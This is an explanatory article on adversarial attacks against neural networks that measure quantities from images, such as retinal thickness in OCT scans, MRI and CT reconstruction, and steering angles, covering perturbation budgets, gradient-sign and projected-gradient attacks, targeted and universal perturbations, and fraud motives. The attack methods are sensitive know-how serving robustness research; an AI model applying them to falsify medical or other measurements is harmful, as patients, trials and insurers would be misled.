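# Adversarial attacks on quantitative imaging outside radiology

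## What a quantitative image is and what an attack on one means

Quantitative imaging produces a number, or a map of numbers, with a defined meaning and usually a unit. A photograph of the back of the eye may show a doctor that the retina looks swollen, while a quantitative scan gives the thickness of the same retina as, for example, 285 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). The Radiological Society of North America founded the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) in 2007. In a fact sheet, the alliance uses the term for the acquisition, extraction and characterisation of quantifiable features from medical images (QIBA, 2018).

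The practice is older than that and extends beyond medicine. *Quantitative Digital Microscopy with Deep Learning* (Midtvedt, Helgadottir and colleagues, 2020) traces it in microscopy back to 1910, when Jean Perrin projected the image of tiny suspended particles onto a sheet of paper, marked their positions by hand every 30 seconds, and used the tracks as evidence for atoms. By 1955 a scanning microscope with a simple analog circuit could count and size cells more than ten times faster than a person. Since about 2015 researchers have increasingly used neural networks for this work. These programs learn from examples how to get from an image to an answer, instead of following rules written by a person.

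In 2013, two groups independently found that they could compute small changes to an input that made a trained neural network's output wrong, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Most of the early work concerned labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph. When the output is a measurement, an attack is judged by how far it can move the number and whether anyone would notice.

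### From light to micrometres

Optical coherence tomography (OCT), the standard way to measure retinal thickness, takes only a few steps. The instrument shines near-infrared light into the eye, at 840 to 870 nanometres in the devices described in *Do different spectral domain OCT hardwares measure the same* (Sander, Al-Abiji et al., 2015). Layers at different depths each reflect a little of this light. The reflected light interferes with a reference beam, and a detector records the resulting spectrum. This spectrum is the raw data, and it isn't recognisable as a retina. Deeper reflectors produce faster ripples across the spectrum, so a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can turn it into a profile of reflectivity against depth. Thousands of these profiles side by side form a cross-section of the retina, with a depth resolution of about 5 to 7 µm.

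Software then has to find two lines in that cross-section: the inner surface of the retina, where it meets the clear gel of the eye, and an outer boundary near the pigment layer behind the light-sensitive cells. The program that Sander and colleagues wrote starts from the brightest row of the image, which usually belongs to the pigment layer, and searches from there for the path across the image that follows the strongest change in brightness. Thickness at any position is the depth of the outer line minus the depth of the inner one:

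$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z^{\text{outer}}_i - z^{\text{inner}}_i\right)$$

Here the sum runs over the $N$ positions inside a circle 1 mm wide at the centre of vision, and $T$ is the number the doctor sees. Akkan and Gorgun (2026), in *Peripheral instability gradient in macular thickness measurements*, found a mean of 258.62 µm in 38 healthy adults on one widely used device. They note that doctors often base treatment decisions on the absolute value and its change over time.

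With this formula, an error in either line directly changes the result. Sander and colleagues saw this effect without any attack. They scanned 37 healthy eyes on two makers' machines, and the built-in software gave averages of 269.83 and 284.08 µm. One maker draws the outer line in front of the pigment layer and the other draws it behind. When the team analysed both sets of scans with its own program, the gap shrank from 14 µm to less than 3 µm. Most of the disagreement therefore came from where the software placed a line, and the two placements differed by only two or three times the depth resolution.

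### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can change the scene in front of the instrument. This is hard with an eye, since the patient sits still while an operator watches, and much easier with a road or a field. A film on the lens or an extra beam of light can alter every image the device takes. Someone with access to the device itself could change the raw data, here the interference spectrum, before any image exists, and the Fourier transform would then carry the change into the cross-section. The stored image is the most convenient target for an experimenter, who needs only a file and a copy of the model. An attacker can also alter the training data long before the patient arrives, and the resulting fault in the model is then present for every later scan.

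Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker controls. Under their scheme, control of the scene, the optics, the raw data or the stored image would all count as control of the test data, meaning the inputs to a finished model. Where the attacker makes the change still matters for a measurement, because the later processing steps differ and may weaken or amplify it.

### The vocabulary of attacks

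An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen by an optimisation procedure to make the output wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write this condition as $d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon$, meaning that the distance between the clean image $x$ and the altered image $\hat{x}$ must not exceed ε. They mostly measure that distance by the largest change to any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ norm. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a budget of 0.004 lets every pixel move by about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and a budget of 0.03 lets it move by about eight.

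The second half of their definition, $f(\hat{x}) \ne y$, requires the model's answer to differ from the true one. This works well for a classifier, but for a measurement the condition is almost always met even without an attack, since a model that estimates thickness will be off by some fraction of a micrometre on almost every scan. A claim about an attack on a measurement therefore has to include how far the attack moved the number and how much the number varies without one.

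A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and may only be able to submit images and read the outputs. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also exploit transferability by training a substitute model, computing a perturbation on it, and relying on the same perturbation to work against the real target.

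An untargeted attack makes the output wrong in any way, while a targeted attack steers it to a chosen value, such as 250 µm for an eye that measures 320 µm. A fraudster usually needs a targeted attack, which is harder. Attackers compute most perturbations for one particular image, but a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that damages the output on many images, so the attacker can prepare it in advance without seeing the scan.

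An adversarial patch is a localised pattern that does not need to be invisible, and there is often no limit on how strongly it changes the pixels it covers. An attacker can print it and stick it in the scene. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* points out that patches on medical images break the consistency of the picture and are often obvious. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of the image. Backdoors require more access than the other attacks, since the attacker has to reach both the training data and the later input.

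### Noise, artefacts and a change of scanner

Retinal thickness readings vary even without an attack. When Sander and colleagues compared scans of 12 patients taken three months apart, readings along the central millimetre differed by an average of 3.2 µm on one machine and 3.6 µm on the other. Disease makes the readings less reliable because the software has trouble finding the retinal boundaries. *Comparison of Central Macular Thickness Measured by Three OCT Models* cites error rates close to zero in normal eyes and between 6% and 38% in eyes with age-related macular degeneration, depending on the device.

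Changing the scanner has the largest effect of all. Akkan and Gorgun put the same 38 people through five machines on the same day and got central averages from 227.85 to 290.73 µm, a spread of 63 µm. *Comparison of retinal thickness measurements among four different optical coherence tomography devices* (2024) reports a gap of about 40 µm between two other instruments. Trained models also suffer from such changes. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe models for prostate MRI that lost 0.05 on average when researchers tested them on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol. (The score in question, the area under the curve, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.)

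An attack differs from ordinary variation, such as noise or a change of scanner, mainly in how it arises rather than in its size. Random noise pushes each pixel up or down by chance, and most of the pushes cancel in the output. An optimiser chooses the direction of every push so that the effects add up. A change of scanner has a large but regular effect, so a clinic can largely correct for it. Sander and colleagues convert the first machine's measurements to the second's by multiplying by 0.9482 and adding 28.945. This turns the first machine's average of 269.83 µm into 284.8 µm, less than 1 µm from what the second machine gave. A fixed formula cannot undo a perturbation that an attacker computes separately for each image.

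A convincing demonstration of an attack needs a control with random noise of the same size, because otherwise the model may be so fragile that any disturbance would change its output. The damage also has to be judged against the ordinary variation in the measurement. A forged shift of 10 µm would be about three times the usual difference between visits on one machine, but a clinic that had just replaced its scanner might not question it.

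### Number, intermediate and label attacks

In a number attack, the experimenters show that the reported quantity has changed, for example from a thickness of 285 µm to 320 µm. In an intermediate attack, they show damage to something from which software would compute the quantity, such as a boundary line or a mask (the set of pixels that the software assigns to a layer or a cell), but do not compute the quantity. In a label attack, only a class changes, for example from "swollen" to "normal".

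Showing that an attack corrupts an intermediate output, such as a segmentation mask, comes close to showing that it changes the final measurement, but errors can cancel when the software calculates that measurement. If an attack shifts both retinal boundaries down by 20 µm, the mask is badly wrong but the thickness is exactly right. Likewise, a cell count stays correct if the software misses one cell and counts one that isn't there.

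Labels are even weaker evidence of how much an attack changed a measurement. Suppose a program calls any retina thicker than 300 µm swollen. An eye that measures 301 µm changes class if the reading falls by 2 µm, which is less than the normal difference between two visits. Conversely, an eye at 400 µm could lose 90 µm and keep its label. Many classifiers also assign a class directly from the pixels without computing a thickness, so they contain no measurement to corrupt.

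Radiology has a clear example of an attack on a label. In a 2021 preprint, a research group trained three copies of VGG16, a standard image classifier, to decide whether a lesion was malignant. One was trained on lung nodules in CT, one on mammograms, and one on brain lesions in MRI. The group then attacked all three with projected gradient descent, a white-box method that changes the image in many small steps while staying within the budget. With a budget of 0.004, the results were as follows.

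| Classifier | Lesions in the data | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | 100% minus accuracy before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2,600 | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Mammography | 1,696 | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| MRI | 4,000 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The group rescaled its images before training, so 0.004 may not be exactly one grey level, but it is tiny either way. At the same budget, a classifier for small photographs of everyday objects fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%.

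The last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy if the attack had reversed every decision, including the mistaken ones. The accuracy under attack is within about one percentage point of this figure, so the attack probably did reverse nearly every decision. That is a dramatic result for a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how far an attack would have moved a measurement. The group warned that findings from two-class tasks might not carry over to regression, in which models output a number.

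### Who would corrupt a measurement

The obvious motive for an attack is money. Dong and colleagues mention insurance fraud and the manipulation of medical outcomes. When doctors base treatment on a thickness measurement, a false reading could justify injections a patient does not need, or make a failing drug look effective in a trial. Outside medicine, a landowner whose payments depend on a satellite estimate of crop area would have a similar motive.

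The prominent real-world examples that Vassilev and colleagues discuss come from face recognition, phishing pages and malware, and none involves a quantity read from an image. They are also rather crude. In the second half of 2020, an American identity service counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks or with pictures and videos of other people. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. The people behind these examples had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

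Most published attacks on imaging are tests. Vassilev and colleagues give worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and Dong and colleagues list assessing robustness first among the incentives. A successful test shows only the minimum damage possible in the worst case, since a better optimiser might do more. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt a real attack. There is some reason to doubt that people would, because someone who can overwrite a scan on a hospital server can perhaps also overwrite the thickness in the patient's record, with much less effort. An optimised perturbation is worth the effort mainly when somebody will check the number against the picture, or when the attacker can reach the scene or the training data but not the record.

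## How a small input change becomes a large measurement error

A model that measures something from an image is a function $f$. It takes the list of pixel values $x$ and returns a number, such as a thickness in micrometres. An attack adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each pixel $i$, and for small enough changes calculus gives a good estimate of the new reading:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

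Here $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the reading to pixel $i$, in micrometres per unit of intensity, where one unit spans black to white. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient, $g$. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute it with backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, by taking derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

### The worst change within a budget

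Under a maximum-change (ℓ∞) budget, no pixel may move by more than ε, and what happens to one pixel has no effect on what the others may do. The attacker therefore raises every pixel with a positive sensitivity by the full ε and lowers every pixel with a negative one by the full ε:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{output change} = \epsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

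Pixels that barely matter get the full change too, because it costs nothing.

A Euclidean (ℓ2) budget limits $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so all the pixels draw on one allowance and the attacker should spend it where the sensitivity is high. The sum in the first formula is a dot product of two arrows, $g$ and $\delta$. For arrows of fixed length it is largest when they point the same way, which gives

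$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{output change} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Both results are cases of a rule that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive for a classifier's loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, a perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most ε can change the loss by up to $\epsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) give a closed form for the perturbation that produces this maximum change in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*. If the limit applies to the sum of the sizes of all pixel changes ($p = 1$), the attacker makes the entire change in the single most sensitive pixel.

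The norm of the gradient is the model's worst-case gain, the largest output change per unit of input change. If the attacker alters raw data instead of the finished image, the gain also depends on the reconstruction step, which can greatly magnify small differences in its input when it is ill-conditioned.

### A thickness reading from 65,536 pixels

A hypothetical linear model estimates retinal thickness from an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel has a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 µm per unit of intensity. Changing one pixel from black to white shifts the estimate by 0.1 µm, too little for anyone to notice.

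Now change every pixel by 1/255, or one grey level. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up:

$$65{,}536 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 25.7\ \text{µm}$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{65{,}536} \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.1\ \text{µm}$$

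The two images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one shifts the reading 256 times as far as the other typically does. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixels. The calculation goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed that a linear model's output can grow by the budget times the average weight magnitude times the number of inputs.

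Both budgets lead to the same perturbation in the special case where all weights are equal. Suppose instead that the same total sensitivity is concentrated in one row of 256 pixels, each with a weight of 25.6 µm per unit, and that all other pixels have zero weight. The Euclidean budget in the table equals the Euclidean length of a one-step change to every pixel.

| Change to the image | Sensitivity spread over all pixels | Sensitivity in one row |
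|---|---|---|
| One grey level per pixel, random signs (standard deviation) | 0.1 µm | 1.6 µm |
| One grey level per pixel, worst signs | 25.7 µm | 25.7 µm |
| Worst change of the same Euclidean length | 25.7 µm | 411 µm |

In the bottom right cell, the attacker changes only the 256 important pixels, by 16 grey levels each. Budgets of "the same size" can therefore allow very different pixel changes under the two norms. Random noise also does relatively more harm when the sensitivity is concentrated, because the worst signs then produce 16 times the error of random ones instead of 256 times.

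If the weights stay fixed, the aligned shift grows to 103 µm at 512 by 512 pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this overstates the growth, because engineers usually start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs. If the weights are halved to 0.05, the aligned shift only doubles, to 51 µm, while the random one stays at 0.1 µm. They proved that the aligned shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels for a wide class of untrained networks. In their experiments this growth persisted after training, though a stronger penalty on large gradients weakened it and eventually removed it. There are also competing explanations for the sensitivity.

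Good accuracy is no protection. For a linear model, the worst squared error within a budget has an exact form, which *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses to study training under attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\big(y - f(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - f(x)| + \epsilon\|g\|_q\big)^2$$

The first term in the bracket on the right is the ordinary error, which a validation study measures. The second depends only on the weights and the budget, and the study would not reveal it. A model that is normally 3 µm off could be 28.7 µm off under the one-grey-level attack. According to *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the mean squared error under attack lies between one and two times the sum of the ordinary mean squared error and $\epsilon^2\|g\|_q^2$.

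### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which applies the ℓ∞ result directly. The attacker chooses a loss, which scores how wrong the output is, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε and adds the result to the image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a Euclidean version that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

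The method is exact on a linear model. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This attack targeted labels and had a large budget, and the digits were almost pure black and white.

The usual loss for a measurement is the squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$, and its gradient is $2(f(x) - y)\,g$. The attack therefore pushes the reading further in whichever direction it was already wrong. If the true thickness is 285 µm and the model in the example reads 287 µm, an attack limited to one grey level raises the reading to about 313 µm. If the model reads 283 µm, an attack with the same limit lowers the reading to about 257 µm.

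An attacker who doesn't know the true thickness might use the model's own reading in place of $y$. Then the error is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the method returns the image unchanged. Balda and colleagues avoid this by taking the gradient at a random point close to the image. The attacker can also increase or decrease $f$ directly instead of using the squared error.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step, with a fresh gradient each time:

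1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keep all values between black and white.
5. Go back to step 2 until the step count runs out, or until the loss stops rising.

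Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attacked tables of normalised data rather than images. They took ten steps of 0.025 and limited the total change to each value to 0.1. A value can reach that limit in four steps, which leaves six in which it can move back if the gradient changes sign.

Repeating the gradient step gains nothing on a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere and both methods end at the same perturbation. It helps when the gradient changes along the way. To test how much the result depends on the starting point, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five small images. The perturbations they found lay far apart, almost at right angles to one another, but for each image they raised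 the loss to nearly the same level. The group conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though it couldn't rule out rare, isolated exceptions. The models were classifiers, so the conjecture needs to be tested separately on models that output measurements.

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on networks that predict a steering angle and an acceleration from a camera image. On one network and seven simulated clips, with a budget of 2 out of 255 grey levels, a single-step attack moved the steering angle by an average of 1.0°, while an iterative attack with the same loss moved it by 16.6°. Curvature may not explain the whole gap, because each perturbation also had to raise the predicted speed, and the single-step attack came much closer to the iterative one on that task, with an increase of 10.8 km/h compared with 18.9 km/h.

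### Reaching a chosen value, or many images at once

An attacker who wants a specific reading $y^*$ minimises $(f(x+\delta) - y^*)^2$ instead of maximising the error. By the linear formula, moving the reading by $\Delta$ requires an ℓ∞ budget of at least $|\Delta| / \|g\|_1$. In the thickness example, lowering an eye's reading from 320 µm to 250 µm requires a budget of 2.7 grey levels per pixel.

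Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, built two attacks of this kind for models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain waves. Both aim to raise the output by at least a set amount $t$, using the loss $\max\{f(x) + t - f(x'),\, 0\}$, where $x'$ is the altered input. The loss is zero once the output has risen by $t$. One attack takes signed gradient steps within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The other also minimises the Euclidean size of the change, and searches for the best trade-off between size and effect.

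With an intended output shift of $t = 0.2$, at least 98.97% of the attempts succeeded in every setting that the group reports in full. In one setting, the attack that also minimised the size of the input change raised a neural network's average output from 0.3715 to 0.5717, almost exactly the intended amount. The signed-step attack changed the input about three times as much and overshot, raising the average to 0.6168. Random noise of about that larger size succeeded in none of the trials.

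The noise control result is slightly suspicious, though, because the models' average error stayed the same to four decimal places in all eight settings. Half of the models were linear, and for one of them the square-root rule predicts a rise from 0.2255 to about 0.234. The zero success rate is still consistent with the rule.

In a linear model, the gradient doesn't depend on the image, so the worst perturbation for one scan is the worst for every scan, which makes it universal. In a real network, the gradient varies between images, so the attacker follows the average gradient over many images and clips the shared pattern to the maximum allowed size after each step. Zhang and colleagues did this in batches of five video frames. Using a single pattern for each video clip, they changed the steering angle by an average of 29.2° on the network described above.

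This is more than the 16.6° from the attack that computed a separate perturbation for each frame. An attacker who treats the frames one by one can also use any shared pattern within the budget, so the per-frame attack must have stopped well short of the worst case. This shows how much a reported error can depend on the optimiser. Each pattern is also "universal" only across the frames of one short clip. The group computed and tested it on the same frames, so the result does not show that the pattern would work on a different street.

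When the output is a map, such as a depth for every pixel, each number in it has its own gradient, and the attacker has to trade them off. Balda and colleagues show that, in the linear approximation, the worst Euclidean perturbation for the whole map can be found exactly, while finding the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Storing all the gradients is also a problem, because one colour image of 680 by 480 pixels with an output of the same size produces hundreds of billions of numbers. In practice, attackers sum the errors into one loss and go back to projected gradient descent.

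### When an attack on a number has succeeded

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it pushes the image across the boundary between two classes. Balda and colleagues note that regression has no natural margin of this kind. Nguyen and Raff point out that a regression model has to respond to differences in its input, or it would return the same value for everything, so some of the change in the output can be correct. Someone therefore has to decide how large a change counts as damage.

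A sensible threshold is the instrument's repeatability, meaning how much its reading varies when it measures the same thing again. In Sander and colleagues' study, readings from the two visits differed by an average of 3.2 µm on one machine. If such differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within about 8 µm. In the thickness example, random noise of one grey level stays far below that limit, while the aligned perturbation causes an error about three times the limit. The visits were three months apart, so the differences may include real changes in the eye. Repeat scans on the same day would give a better threshold.

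This threshold suits a single reading but is too lenient for an average. In a trial with 100 patients, the random differences mostly cancel out, and the corresponding limit for the mean falls to about 0.8 µm. An attacker who adds 3 µm to every reading would go unnoticed in each patient but still shift the trial's result.

Published studies of attacks on regression models have used other criteria. Nguyen and Raff use no threshold and report the mean squared error under attack. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) also uses no threshold. It defines the adversarial example as the point within the budget that causes the largest deviation, and reports the resulting error. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but an average can hide whether the attack changed every reading slightly or a few readings by a large amount.

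Other groups let the attacker choose a minimum deviation, as Meng and colleagues did with $t = 0.2$. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained a network to add realistic fog to road scenes, using a loss that rewards changing the predicted steering angle by at least a chosen amount. The average deviation was nearly one radian, or about 60°. Because the fog visibly changes the picture, this result doesn't show how much error a small input change can cause.

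An attack's success rate means very little without the threshold used to define success. Zhang and colleagues used four thresholds. On the network with the 29.2° average, the same attack succeeded on 96.3% of the frames at a threshold of 3.5°, 89.5% at 14°, 76.5% at 21° and 45.4% at 28°.

How large a change the 3.5° cut-off represents also depends on the model's usual error. Based on the validation errors that Zhang and colleagues list, this network is typically off by about 0.8° without an attack, so 3.5° is a clear departure. A second network, which they tested on real videos with a budget of 5 grey levels, is typically off by about 2.6°. The attack moved its output by an average of 3.54°, not much more than its usual error.

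*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) also considers harm to the victim. A targeted attack can miss its target and still do harm, so distance to the target is not enough to assess it. For attacks that aim at a range of values, the paper proposes an error score that measures only how far the forecast falls outside that range. A clinic could use the same idea with a range based on its instrument's repeatability.

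The baseline used to measure the change also matters. In their success rates, Meng et al. and Zhang et al. compare the attacked output with the clean output, while Nguyen and Raff compare it with the true value. If a retina is 285 µm thick and an attack moves the reading from 283 to 287 µm, the reading has changed by 4 µm but its error is still 2 µm.

### Where the linear picture fails

The gradient formula is exact only for infinitely small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched their experiments on image classifiers, so the linear part probably accounts for most of the damage at small budgets. The formula becomes unreliable at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that their perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as the budget grew, and some pointed partly against it. In the thickness example, the formula gives a shift of 206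 µm for a change of eight grey levels. A real network's response would probably stop being linear well before that, and the actual error could be larger or smaller.

An attacker also cannot make a black pixel darker, and the gel in front of the retina is almost black in a retinal scan. If half the pixels were fully black and the attack needed to darken half of those, it would lose a quarter of its effect, and the shift would drop from 25.7 to 19.3 µm.

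The formula fails most completely for software that chooses between discrete options. A program that looks for the strongest edge, like the one Sander and colleagues wrote, may return the same boundary after a slight change to the image. Its gradient is then zero, and the formula predicts no damage at any budget. But if two layers have edges of nearly equal strength, a further change of one grey level can make the boundary jump from one to the other and change the measured thickness by tens of micrometres. Cell counts also jump, because they change in whole cells. A zero gradient doesn't stop an attacker either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work from 2018 that broke defences based on hidden gradients by computing the attack on a smooth approximation of the model.

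## Attacks on image reconstruction and enhancement

MRI and CT scanners, like OCT instruments, record data that software turns into an image. An MRI scanner picks up radio signals from the body, and a CT scanner records how much the body weakens X-rays from each direction. Other software may then sharpen or clean the image. An attacker can target either the reconstruction or the enhancement.

### Working backwards from the data

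The instrument turns an object $x$ into data $y$, and the software solves an inverse problem to recover $x$ from $y$. In the simplest case, $y = Ax + e$, where the matrix $A$ describes the instrument and $e$ is noise.

A toy instrument with two components shows the difficulty. Let $x_1$ be the overall brightness of an object and $x_2$ a fine detail. The instrument records the brightness fully but only a fraction $r$ of the detail:

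$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & r \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Exact inversion divides $y_2$ by $r$, so at $r = 0.01$ a measurement error of 0.001 in $y_2$ becomes an image error of 0.1. The same error in $y_1$ stays at 0.001. An attacker with access to the raw data would therefore put the whole change into $y_2$.

An attacker who can change only the object gets no amplification from inversion. If the instrument weakens a detail by a factor of 100, it records a change of 0.001 in that detail as 0.00001, and inversion turns that back into 0.001. The size of an attack also depends on where it is measured, because a change of 0.001 in the raw data has the same effect as a change of 0.1 in the object. A perturbation budget for a reconstruction attack therefore means little unless it is clear whether it limits changes to the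 raw data or to the object.

Practical software avoids exact inversion and adds a penalty on large values. In the toy case it can choose the $x_2$ that minimises $(y_2 - r x_2)^2 + \lambda x_2^2$, which gives

$$\hat{x}_2 = \frac{r\,y_2}{r^2 + \lambda}$$

This simple penalty makes the reconstruction more stable but suppresses detail. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the gain falls from 100 to 50, but a true detail of 1 comes out as 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the gain falls to about 1 and the detail to 0.01.

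To shorten an MRI scan, operators skip many of the spatial frequencies that make up the image. For those frequencies $r$ is zero, and the software has to fill them in using an assumption about what images look like. Total-variation minimisation, a classical method, assumes that images are mostly smooth with few edges, so it looks for an image that fits the data and has the smallest sum of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. A neural network learns its assumption from examples. If the unmeasured $x_2$ equalled $x_1$ in every training image, a network could copy the measurement $y_1$ in its place. The network would be perfectly stable, but wrong for any patient whose $x_2$ differed from $x_1$.

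### The dispute over learned reconstruction

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They searched for a small change $r$ to the image that would greatly change the reconstruction $f$, by maximising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, not the fraction from the toy example. The second term discourages large changes but sets no fixed limit, so the size of the perturbation depends on $\lambda$ and on when the search stops. For Deep MRI, a network that reconstructs heart scans from 33% of the frequencies, the group stopped the search after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. The smallest perturbation was invisible, yet the reconstruction contained false structures that a doctor might mistake for anatomy. The largest made the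 reconstruction almost unrecognisable.

For AUTOMAP, another MRI network, the group perturbed the raw data directly. They had drawn a small heart symbol into a brain scan, and it gradually disappeared from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. Two more networks also produced clear artefacts. A classical method given the same perturbed inputs was hardly affected. The group concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods, although they presented these results as pictures, without error values.

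The comparison is weaker because Antun and colleagues computed every perturbation against a network and then passed it to the classical method. They tested whether the perturbations transfer but did not search for the classical method's own worst case.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both neural networks and total-variation minimisation. They limited the Euclidean size of the change to the raw data to a percentage of the data's own size, then searched for the change that caused the largest error relative to the true image, restarting each search from several random points. Because total-variation minimisation is iterative, they wrote out its steps as one long calculation and took the gradient through that. They trained more than 25 networks, adding random noise to the training data.

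In a test on real knee scans from fastMRI, a public dataset, the reconstructions used about 17% of the frequencies. An attack of 2.5% raised the average error of total variation from 8.39% to 12.96%. The error of U-Net, a standard image-to-image network used here to clean up a rough first reconstruction, rose from 8.18% to 9.84%. The best network, ItNet, alternates between cleaning the image and adjusting it to fit the measured data more closely. Its error rose from 7.08% to 9.20%.

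They compared attacks with random noise on simulated MRI scans of random ellipses. The table gives the average error over 50 images, with the noise or attack at 8% of the data.

| Method | No noise | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.44% | 5.52% | 20.72% |
| U-Net | 2.94% | 3.72% | 20.41% |
| ItNet | 1.45% | 2.50% | 18.98% |

The three methods perform about equally badly under worst-case noise. Genzel and colleagues also describe the gap between the effects of random and worst-case noise as comparable for all methods, but in this experiment it is wider for the networks. Random noise barely affects the U-Net, so a routine noise test would reveal little about its vulnerability to attack.

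They suspected that training on noise-free data had made earlier networks unstable. In a test on handwritten digits, ItNet's error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise only when it had been trained on noise-free data. This explanation may not cover every case, since Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included white noise.

The choice of frequencies also matters. Genzel and colleagues switched from a star-shaped sampling pattern to the parallel lines used in the fastMRI competition. Both total variation and a network then produced false lines under attack, even though the new pattern kept 23% of the data instead of 17%.

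Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four methods of reconstructing ten knee images from a quarter of the usual data. Two were trained networks, U-Net and VarNet. The third was ConvDecoder, a network that needs no training because it is fitted to each scan separately. The fourth was a classical method that assumes the image's wavelet transform, which describes the image by patterns of different sizes, has few large values. They computed perturbations for each method and tested each one on all four methods.

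Each method was vulnerable to perturbations made for it, but those made for U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa. This explains how Antun and colleagues could find the classical method unaffected. The group plots the losses but gives no numbers in the text. It warns against ranking the methods, because the search for perturbations may come closer to the worst case for one than for another.

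The transfer results are not all consistent. In the ellipse experiment, Genzel and colleagues computed a perturbation for ItNet and found that it produced the same false ellipses in total variation reconstruction. They concluded that the attack had added real ellipse-like features to the data, which any faithful method would reproduce.

Genzel and colleagues call networks robust because they do no worse than total variation, while Darestani and colleagues call all methods vulnerable because each loses quality under an attack designed for it. The two labels partly describe the same finding, and neither group found that trained networks are generally less stable than classical methods. Antun and colleagues did show that particular networks can fail badly, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

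Even when a reconstruction is stable, the analysis that follows it can be vulnerable to attack. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and attacked the whole chain. The reconstructed image still clearly showed a 9, but the classifier mislabeled it, whether the image came from a network or from total variation. This attack targeted a label, so a program that measures thickness or area from the reconstruction would need its own test.

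### Inserting a chosen detail

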